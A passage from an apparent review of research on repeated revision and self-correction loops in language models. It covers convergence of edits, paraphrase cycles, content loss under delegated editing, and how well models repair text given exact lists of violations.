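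In a separate test by Li that allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again, DeepSeek-Chat repaired 20% of its errors in the first round and made almost no further progress. At a constant rate, it would have repaired about half of them by the third round. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku kept improving through the third round and repaired more than 60%. Extrapolating from the first round would have greatly overestimated the repairs by DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model and the one with the least to gain from extra rounds.

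A different mix of tasks causes a similar problem. Reitich estimated rates on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from one overall pair of rates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new problems all came from a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8. Rates measured on easy cases may not hold for hard ones.

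The model also leaves out each output's history, so a wrong output has the same chance of repair whether it has just gone wrong or has stayed wrong through five attempts. This assumption suited Yang and colleagues' experiment because their loop, unlike Self-Refine, passed on only the latest answer.

Reitich tested whether the effect of the next step on an answer can be predicted just from whether the answer is right or wrong. Mistral answered each problem, then answered it again when given Llama 3.2's solution, and Qwen 2.5 checked and fixed the result. Multiplying the probabilities for the two steps predicted their combined effect well on average, but in the worst group of problems, one predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points. An answer's history seems to matter somewhat, though small samples may explain part of the error.

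Finally, the model classes every output as either right or wrong. In the Mill Street run, the notice went from two violations to one, but the model would class it as wrong both times. A repair that made a bad notice worse would also go uncounted. This matters most for long documents, which may need many repairs before they meet every requirement. A loop could be steadily improving such a document while its measured repair rate is zero.

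Repair and damage rates also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) found that when models changed an answer, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. This figure includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't lower accuracy, so it is not a damage rate.

One of their tests shows how far apart the two figures can be. GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions and changed about 22% of them. Of the new answers, 66% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. Corrections must have added about 7 points, so changes from right to wrong must have removed about 9, which implies a damage rate of roughly 14%. The paper reports that under 2% of all changes were made to right answers, but accuracy would have risen if that were true in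 this test.

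## Does prose settle when a model revises it again and again, and what is lost?

The two-rate model rarely fits prose, because a paragraph can have many good versions and there is no single correct one to compare against. Researchers studying repeated revision by models have therefore mostly asked whether the text stops changing. It usually does, or it ends up alternating between two wordings. The results are less reassuring on whether the text keeps all its original content.

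### How quickly the edits shrink

In their ten-round experiment with GPT-5.5, Wu and colleagues measured each revision by its Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives the size of the edit as a share:

Δₜ = distance(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁) / length of the longer version

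Vₜ is the abstract after t rounds. The 15-word notice about Mill Street has 81 characters, so changing "Mill" to "Hill" gives a change of 1/81, or about 1.2%.

The 50 abstracts came from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Wu and colleagues ran them at the default temperature and at zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. They also ran 15 abstracts from the 2020 conference, which predate the widespread use of language models for writing.

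| | 2025, default temperature | 2025, temperature zero | 2020, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds until that happened | 4.66 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Passed the looser test (two edits in a row under 2%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds until that happened | 2.42 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| Average edit in round 10 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 0.10% |
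| Came back unchanged in round 10 | 56% | 92% | 80% |

Most of the editing happened early. At temperature zero, the first round changed 5.9% of the average 2025 abstract and 7.6% of the average 2020 one. At the default temperature, the average edit closely followed an exponential curve:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% per round, and the second is constant, so the predicted change never reaches zero. By this formula, the first revision changes 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0%, the third 1.6% and the fifth 0.8%. In an abstract of 1,200 characters, the constant term is about eight characters a round, which is enough to move a comma and replace a short word.

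The curve fits very well (R² = 0.99), but it has three adjustable parameters and is fitted to only ten averages. Averages can fall smoothly even if individual abstracts suddenly stop changing. Δₜ compares only consecutive versions, so an abstract that alternated between "dataset" and "data set" would look the same as one that received a new trivial change every time.

Some of the fixed points were not permanent. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 28 did so in round 10, so the other 19 had started changing again. Random sampling can explain this, but four abstracts did the same at temperature zero. A deterministic repairer would never change a text it had already returned unchanged, so GPT-5.5 must have kept some randomness even at that setting. One unchanged round is a good sign that a text is close to settling, but the next round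 may still change it.

The prompt probably helped the abstracts settle, because it told the model to prefer revisions that genuinely improved the text, leave alone sentences that were already optimal, and avoid replacing words with synonyms. Wu and colleagues also tested only one model, with its explicit reasoning turned off, on short texts that professional researchers had already edited for publication. Longer or rougher documents could take more rounds.

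### Are the settled abstracts better?

To find out whether ten rounds had improved the abstracts, Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth in each of 10 sets from the temperature-zero run. It picked the tenth as the best every time.

| Average score out of 5 | Original | After round 1 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
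| Conciseness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Scientific style | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Technical fidelity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Unnecessary change | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The evidence is thin because one model did all the judging, with no human experts. The scores are also a little odd. Conciseness rose by 0.3 points in the first round and by another 0.8 over the next nine, even though the average abstract first came back unchanged in fewer than three rounds. The second and third rounds may have made small but valuable cuts. Or the judge may have given higher scores to whichever version appeared to be the final one, since the paper doesn't mention shuffling the versions or hiding their order.

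The perfect fidelity scores don't rule out a fairly high rate of damage, because they cover only ten abstracts. If revision distorted the meaning of 26% of abstracts, a sample of ten would still contain no distorted ones about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the judge would notice every distortion, which is doubtful for a model comparing technical abstracts.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that GPT-5.5 soon stops changing an abstract under these instructions, and that another model rates the result favorably.

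### Why paraphrasing ends in a cycle

Models behave differently when the task is to paraphrase. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They ran similar tests on Chinese sentences and English paragraphs. Most of the models came to alternate between two similar groups of wordings, even though a language offers an enormous number of ways to say the same thing.

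One of the sentences was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster is a "safeguard" that keeps a majority from "dominating" the minority. In round 8 it changed these words to "protection" and "overpowering", and in round 9 it changed them back. The round 9 sentence still differed from the round 7 one because it kept "simple majority" from round 8.

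Wang and colleagues scored this tendency as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart, so a score of 1 would mean that every version exactly matched the one two rounds before. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86 on the English sentences, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. The score alone can't prove that there is a cycle, because a text that never changed would also score 1. Comparing every version with every other gives better evidence. The versions from even-numbered rounds resembled one another, as did those from odd-numbered rounds, and the two groups differed.

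The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random each round, rotated among four models, or raised the temperature to 1.5. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. A longer prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67, but the alternation remained.

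Whether the text settles may depend on the task. Suppose a model's most likely wording for a sentence is A and its second most likely is B. If it is asked to improve the sentence only where necessary, it can return A when it receives A, and the text has reached a fixed point. If it is asked to paraphrase A, it has to return something different, so it produces B. When it then has to paraphrase B, A is allowed again, and the loop alternates between A and B indefinitely.

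Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They showed the model both the previous and current versions and required the new paraphrase to differ from both. The cycle then had three steps instead of two, as we would expect if the model returns to A as soon as the rules permit.

Wang and colleagues themselves emphasize that paraphrasing is reversible. A sentence is always a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so the next paraphrase can return to the original. They also found high scores for other tasks, including translation between English and Chinese (0.87), polishing (0.86) and simplification (0.83).

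The polishing result is harder to interpret, because a model can polish a good text by leaving it alone. Wu and colleagues told their model it could do that, but the polishing prompt was only "Please polish the following text". Some of the polished paragraphs may also have been close to a fixed point, which would raise the score. The two studies used models from different generations, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Running a single model with both prompts would show how much the wording matters.

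### Vague and specific requests

People often just ask a model to make something better. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared such vague requests with specific ones. Four models each wrote a first answer and revised it 11 times, on 50 tasks in each of three domains: scientific ideas, data-science code and difficult competition mathematics. The vague requests were to improve the work, make it better or refine it. The specific ones named a goal, such as a more practical idea or faster code.

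From the second turn on, each model saw only its latest answer and the instruction, without the original task. This makes the test harsher than most real revision, especially for code.

When models repeatedly revised ideas, most of the change came early, and by about turn 5 the changes were small and steady. Models differed in how long they kept producing new wording. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to be more novel, 84% of the two- and three-word phrases in its final answers were new to the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was below 9% under every instruction, and its answers grew to as much as 16 times their original length. Asking for novelty raised originality at first but made the ideas less feasible over time, while asking for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to full marks for feasibility by turn 8.

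On coding tasks, the stronger models did best on their first attempt. Claude passed the tests on 90% of tasks in one set of runs, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The missing task description probably explains much of the drop in pass rates, because the tests check for particular outputs, and a model that can't see what those are may change them while tidying up.

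The scores from a model acting as judge did not reflect the damage. When Claude was told to refine its code, the average score Gemini gave for the soundness of the logic rose slightly over the 12 turns, from 5.00 to 5.19. A loop that relied on that score would have continued, even though tests showed that most of the code no longer worked.

In mathematics, later turns helped when the request was specific in the right way. Llama reached about 82% correct by turn 12 when asked to explain each step in more detail, compared with 34% for "improve", 44% for "make it better" and at most 16% for "refine". Asking for an alternative method, which is just as specific, left it at 22% or less.

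The mathematics percentages may be too high. Across all the instructions, Llama started at only 6.9%, and it would be surprising if a small model could solve 82% of problems this hard just by elaborating on its own mistakes. The grader was a Gemini model that read all 12 turns together with the correct answer, so it may have scored long solutions too highly. The ranking of the instructions is probably more reliable than the percentages.

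Javaji and colleagues conclude that a loop with vague instructions tends to converge, then drift, then collapse. The evidence fits this description well for code but not for mathematics, where two of the three vague instructions left Llama performing far better than it did at the start.

### When the score settles but the text may not

A model's behavior can also level off while its wording keeps changing. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of repeatedly telling a model to avoid bias or toxic language without pointing out specific problems. They tested six tasks for five or ten rounds each, using Zephyr 7B, a small open model, for text and GPT-4 for tasks with images. Two of the image tasks and one writing task were unrelated to morality.

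Performance improved and then stayed roughly level in all six tasks. It usually levelled off after the first round on multiple-choice questions, while toxicity in generated text took up to about six rounds on average. Liu and colleagues use "convergence" to mean that the score stopped changing. This is a weaker condition than a fixed point, where the text itself stops changing, because two sentences can be equally inoffensive and differ entirely in content.

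To explain the leveling off, they used a simple classifier, trained to recognize toxic text, to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity. Repeating the moral instruction moved the activity away from toxicity until it stabilized, and the model's answers became less varied.

However, the model could still change. When Liu and colleagues inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8, its internal activity immediately shifted toward toxicity, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds. The stable score seems to have depended on repeating the same instruction every round. For a repair loop, stability under one prompt is therefore poor evidence of stability under another.

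The paper refers to "convergence guarantees", which is too strong for a pattern that lasted at most ten rounds and came mostly from one small model. The earlier *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models were not morally sensitive and did not use outside feedback effectively. The two papers' findings could both be true, because a model may follow an instruction to be inoffensive without being able to tell which part of its answer was offensive.

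A toxicity score also leaves out whatever else the revision removed. A model can make a paragraph less toxic by deleting half of it.

### What happens to content nobody asked to change

Measuring such losses is difficult because it normally requires a correct version of every edited document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this requirement by using edits that can be undone. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including recipes, subtitles, music notation, crystal structures and Python code.

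One of the documents is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organization. The test works like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in order of date.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger. If the model did both jobs perfectly, the two match.
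4. The model receives the merged ledger, with any errors it now contains, and the next pair of instructions.

Ten such pairs make 20 interactions. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs came up more than once.

For each domain, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the document's content and scores how much of it survived, ignoring differences that don't matter. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. The ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%.

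All 19 models lost content. The table shows the three best and one older model.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the best three models lost about 25% and all 19 lost about half. Losses were larger on longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

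Python was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python files almost perfectly, scoring at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to be strongest in domains where a program can verify the answer, which makes training easier.

The two studies gave different kinds of instructions, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Javaji and colleagues' results, where the failing code was also Python. Laban and colleagues told the models exactly what to change, while most of Javaji and colleagues' instructions left the goal open and didn't include the task. Models that can preserve a program through 20 precise edits may still ruin one when asked only to improve it.

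Most of the loss came from occasional large failures, although the average scores make it look gradual. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for over 80% of the damage. About 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's included at least one. Many documents therefore had little damage while others lost a great deal at once, so a short trial could easily miss the large failures.

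Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A word count may reveal a missing section but not an altered figure in a ledger, which the person who delegated the work may have no reason to look for.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. With tools, a model can replace one line of a file without damaging the others, but the models often rewrote files by hand when they could have edited them with code. They also had to process two to five times as much input. The two models that used code most, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, had the smallest drops.

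### How far these results reach

DELEGATE-52 measures repeated editing without a check-and-repair loop. No checker examined the documents between steps, and the models had no chance to correct their mistakes. The edits were also much more drastic than a typical repair, since splitting and merging a ledger involves every line in it. The 25% figure is therefore not an estimate of the damage that 20 rounds of proofreading would do.

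The researchers made a similar point in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to public discussion of the paper in May 2026. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and their tools as simpler than those in commercial systems. They say commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialized software. That is plausible, especially for documents with a strict format, but the response gives no measurements of how much these safeguards help.

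Newer models have also replaced all of those in the table. The response includes no scores for them, so the best guide is the trend in the original results. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the two models are 16 months apart. Today's models probably lose less than a quarter of a document under the same conditions.

But the problem had not disappeared by July 2026. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark in which agents edit documents in their native file formats, reports that performance fell substantially on tasks that required many dependent steps and required agents to preserve a document's structure. Its scores aren't comparable with those from DELEGATE-52, so they can't show how much models had improved.

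### How a text can settle after losing information

In DELEGATE-52, losses slowed as the editing went on. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in its first round trip. If it had lost the same share of what remained in each of the next nine, it would have finished at about 56 instead of 71.5. When Laban and colleagues continued to 100 interactions, the later part of the run did much less damage than the earlier part, although no model stopped losing content altogether. One likely reason is that the most fragile content goes first. If so, a document can look more stable from its recent changes because little easily damaged content is left.

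The same can happen in ordinary prose. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a paragraph praising Australia says that goods originally made all over the world are now made there. The first paraphrase says only that these goods are "available" in Australia, and no later version restores the original claim. The paragraph also calls Australia the best country in the world, which becomes one of the finest places by round 3 and one of the most remarkable by round 7. For most of the models, similarity in meaning to the original dropped in the first round and then changed little, because later rounds mainly replaced words with synonyms.

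This kind of loss is usually permanent because the model receives only the latest version. Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, but from round 2 on, that instruction could protect only the claims that had survived round 1. They also instructed it not to add new information, so if it complied, it would not restore a missing claim even if it could guess what the claim was.

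In the two-rate model, each fact in the text has a damage rate above zero and a repair rate close to zero. If each round loses 2% of the remaining facts and the text stops changing after three rounds, about 94% of the facts survive. Later rounds would lose no more, so the loop would look stable. At the same rate of loss, a text that took ten rounds to settle would keep about 82%.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Changing "Mill Street" to "Hill Street" in the water notice is an edit of 1.2% and leaves the word count the same. If the next round made no changes, the notice would pass Wu and colleagues' test for approximate convergence even though it warned the wrong residents. In a 1,200-character abstract, one wrong digit changes less than 0.1% of the text, far below the 0.7% that GPT-5.5 kept changing at the default temperature. Wu and colleagues suggest using small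 edits to decide when to stop because they are a reasonable sign that further rounds will do little, but small edits don't rule out harm from earlier rounds.

Builders also cannot rely on a general-purpose judge to catch the errors. Laban and colleagues compared their specialized scoring programs with standard measures of text similarity and with GPT-5.4 as a judge, and none of these alternatives accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the specialized scores. This is another reason to be careful with the perfect fidelity scores that Gemini gave to Wu and colleagues' abstracts.

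A more dependable check compares the latest version with the original instead of with the version before it. Ten edits of just under 2% each can change nearly a fifth of a text, though each version differs only slightly from the one before. For documents with a regular structure, a program can make the comparison item by item, as in DELEGATE-52. For ordinary prose, a loop could at least list the names, dates, figures and main claims in the first draft and look for each of them in the last.

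## Is a complete and correct list of violations enough?

A complete and correct list of violations, such as the names and figures missing from a document, is now almost enough for the best language models to repair it when the requirements are simple and countable. Many other models keep failing even with a perfect list. Many researchers once thought that producing the list was the hard part and that a language model could do the rest.

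### Why researchers suspected the feedback

In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in self-correction was generating reliable feedback, not using it. But they expected self-correction to work well on tasks whose errors are easy to spot, such as writing a sentence that includes five given words.

Later evidence supports much of this. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in fields from law to mathematics. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten yes/no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers passed 29.5% of the time. The table shows its results after four revisions with different kinds of help.

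| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Passed after four revisions |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 31.3% |
| The checklist, without its results | 75.8% |
| The items it had failed | 94.7% |

The model could fix most of its errors once it had the graders' criteria. The comparison may overstate its ability to repair errors, though, because most of the checklists came from reference answers, so a failed item could reveal part of the solution.

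The list also has to be complete. When Lee and colleagues reported on only half the checklist, models fixed the reported items but struggled with the others. Small models had trouble even with full feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose only from 1.4% to 30.1%. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of real issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

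Feedback can also be useless if the critic doesn't know the requirements. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could solve a task within a set number of attempts, with feedback after each failure. On tasks that required specialist knowledge, models went on to meet 73.8% of the requirements they had first missed when critics had the grading criteria. When critics lacked the criteria, models met 36.8%, about the same as when they tried again from scratch without feedback (36.5%).

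### Nineteen models and an exact checker

Language models did much of the grading in these experiments, so some failures may have been due to bad feedback. Jiang and colleagues removed that possibility in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. Their checker is a program that applies fixed rules and reports every remaining violation, and the same rules decide whether a text passes. They used three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each:

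- Length tasks set an exact word count between 10 and 500 and list a few words or phrases that the text must contain.
- Word tasks require particular words, in some cases at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
- Sentence tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

A person had already written a valid answer to every word task and sentence task, so impossible requirements can't explain the failures on those tasks. The word counts in the length tasks also came from human answers.

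Each of the 19 models wrote its own first draft and had up to eight rounds to repair it. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of cases that passed by the end. The last row is the average for all 19.

| Model | Length | Word | Sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
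| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |
| All 19 models | 42.2 | 47.3 | 77.1 | 55.5 |

For the two best models, an exact list of violations was nearly enough. Their success on the length tasks came almost entirely from the loop, since only 5.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts passed. The share of its texts that passed rose to 32.4% after one round, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 29% of its failing texts in the first round, 45% in the second, 58% in the third and 75% in the fourth. This repair rate rose even though the texts still failing in later rounds are usually the hardest, probably because many of them were getting closer to the target.

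Model size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did much better on the length tasks and on average than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many.

The results also help to test what Kamoi and colleagues expected of easily checked tasks, because they show that a requirement can be easy to check but hard to meet. Jiang and colleagues ran the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training in following instructions. It passed 88.3% of the cases that only required certain words to appear. It passed none that specified a word's position or the last word of a sentence, though a program can check those just as easily.

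The large gaps between models clearly came from how they revised rather than from the quality of their first drafts. Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts to repair on 240 length tasks. From GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B reached 85.4% and GLM itself 8.3%. From Llama's drafts, Llama reached 76.2%, Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1% and GLM 12.9%. Llama did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own, though those differences could be due to chance.

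### Asking for ten words and getting fifteen

Length tasks make a model's response to feedback easy to measure, because the checker says exactly how many words to add or cut. Suppose a text is e words too long and the repairer makes g times the requested change. The new error is

e′ = (1 − g)e

The repair is exact when g = 1, too small when g is below 1, and too large when g is above 1. The error shrinks as long as g is between 0 and 2, so even a repairer that cuts 15 words when it should cut 10 ought to approach the target.

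But word counts are whole numbers, so a repairer has to round its changes. Suppose the target is 100 words and the first draft has 116. One repairer always makes one and a half times the requested change, rounded up, and another always makes half the requested change, rounded down.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, g = 1.5 | 116 | 92 | 104 | 98 | 101 | 99 | 101 | 99 | 101 |
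| Words, g = 0.5 | 116 | 108 | 104 | 102 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

In the first round, the overshooting repairer needs to cut 16 words but cuts 24. It then needs to add 8 but adds 12. By round 4 it is one word over, but it can't change one and a half words, so it changes two and alternates between 101 and 99. The cautious repairer also gets to 101 and stays there. Neither will ever pass, even though both got accurate feedback in every round.

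Real models are less regular. Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same 24 texts and asked them to lengthen or shorten each one by 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. They plotted each model's median change in word count for each request, then repeated the test on 48 new texts. Each model's curve had much the same shape both times.

Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when shortening a text and added too little when lengthening one. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change of zero words for every request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Gemma 2 9B's median changes were fairly close to those requested, but it passed only 29.6% of the length tasks. A median can be right even when many individual edits miss, and an edit that is off by one word fails an exact word count.

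Training a model to follow instructions changed these responses, but not always in the same way. The table shows how one edit changed the new texts. The categories overlap because an edit can go in the right direction but overshoot so far that the error grows.

| Model | Right direction | Error grew | Word count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
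| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-trained | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

After training, Llama's edits usually moved toward the target. Qwen made fewer harmful edits, but about half its edits didn't change the word count. Qwen could therefore be safer for a single round but less useful in a loop.

The curves describe single edits better than they predict a whole run. Jiang and colleagues used them to forecast changes in word count during separate runs by nine of the models. A model's own curve was off by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for one curve shared by all. Most of that improvement came from two models, the base version of Llama and Qwen3 1.7B. For six of the nine, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

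### How failed runs end

That last result makes sense if many failing runs have stopped making progress. Most failing runs on the length tasks were stuck or cycling, as were most on the word and sentence tasks.

| | Length | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |
| Ended with three identical drafts | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
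| Repeated a draft in some other way | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Never repeated a draft | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Weak models account for most of these runs because they fail more often. The pattern also varies between models. Qwen3 1.7B mostly got stuck on the length tasks, while Granite 3.3 8B and Falcon-H1 7B never repeated a draft in a large share of their failed runs. A loop that stopped only when it detected a repeat would miss many of those runs.

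In the main experiment, the 12 models that the researchers ran on their own machines always chose the most likely next word, which makes repetition more likely. In a test on 60 length tasks, adding randomness did little to improve the success rate. Llama 3.1 8B passed 83.3% of the tasks without it and 83.9% on average with it, Gemma rose from 36.7% to 38.9%, and Qwen3 14B fell from 18.3% to 13.3%.

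Among 6,274 length runs still failing after round 4, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to pass by round 8. After adjusting for the model, the current error, missing phrases and several other differences, Jiang and colleagues estimated that going from no repeats to only repeats multiplied the odds of passing by 0.047. If a run with no repeats had an even chance of passing, a comparable run with only repeats would have a chance of about 4.5%.

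This association doesn't show that repetition causes failure. A case that is unusually hard for a model could make it both repeat itself and fail, and the adjustment can't account for everything that makes a case hard.

Jiang and colleagues continued 144 of the failed runs to round 32, and only 12 passed. Ten of those 12 were among the 24 extended runs by Llama 3.1 8B. Another 113 were still failing at round 32, and in the remaining 19 the conversation had grown too long for the model to process.

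### What happens when the model loses its history

The growing conversation might cause repetition, since a model may copy a draft that already appears several times in it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one in two ways, once with all the earlier drafts and feedback, and once with only the task, the current draft and the current list of violations.

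The main test used selected length runs, 83 by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 by GLM-4 9B. Removing the history made Llama 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round, and GLM 49 points more likely. The next edit was also more likely to go in the right direction and reduce the error.

The final success rate changed much less. Llama passed 18 of the 83 cases without the history and nine with it, while GLM passed ten of 120 without it and four with it. Llama's gain had borderline statistical significance. Most runs went from one wrong text to another. If repetition were the main cause of failure, stopping it should have made more of them succeed.

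A smaller test on 60 of GLM's word and sentence tasks shows the same gap as the history gets shorter.

| History kept | Wrote a new draft next | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Last two drafts and their feedback | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Last draft and its feedback | 51.7% | 3.3% |
| None | 66.7% | 5.0% |

In tests of three other models, removing the history reduced repetition in some cases and made it worse in others, depending on the model and the task. Falcon-H1 7B became 36 points more likely to write a new draft when the task fixed the position of certain words, but 61 points less likely when it fixed the last words of sentences. Final success changed by −1.4 to +6.2 points across the nine combinations of model and task, except in one combination with only 11 cases.

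The design of the test explains some of the negative effects. If a model receives a list of violations and returns its draft unchanged, deleting the history recreates the prompt that the model has just answered, so a model without randomness should return the same text again. This happened in 199 of 209 such cases. When Jiang and colleagues left out those cases, removing the history made new drafts more likely in seven of the nine combinations. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

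Earlier attempts can also contain useful information. When Yen and colleagues replaced them with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a set of medical questions but hardly changed on programming tasks. Restarting with less history may be worth trying when a loop is stuck, but it isn't a dependable fix.

### When a model keeps its wrong answer

Adding three words is a mechanical change, but feedback often requires a model to give up a conclusion. *Feedback Friction*, by a different team (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), studied this using questions with known answers. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it had been given along with the worked solution if there was one. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

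Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25% below the level they should have reached by making full use of the feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they fell 3 to 8% short.

On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two choices after feedback that those choices were wrong, although they could in principle have succeeded by ruling out one option after another. In more than 95% of cases, their replies included statements that they understood the feedback and would change their answer, so an agreeable reply is poor evidence of a repair.

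Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had a separate model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the tested models still got wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the task and the model tested, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to not using clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. But on one broad set of exam questions, it attributed about 30% of the failures to poor feedback. The feedback was therefore good but, unlike the word counts in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, not perfect.

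Confidence may be part of the explanation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues measured a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking how much the meaning of its answers varied. Answers that varied little, which indicates high confidence, were harder to correct. A simpler measure, the average probability that the model gave to each piece of its first answer, didn't predict the outcome on multiplication problems.

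They also tried forcing the models to explore. Gradually adding randomness did little by itself. It worked better when they generated 25 answers each time and discarded any that had already failed, but accuracy stayed below the target.

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, but some newer ones have similar trouble. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 842 revisions by various models. It classified 44% as addressing all the outstanding feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. On programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the code that had just failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did this.

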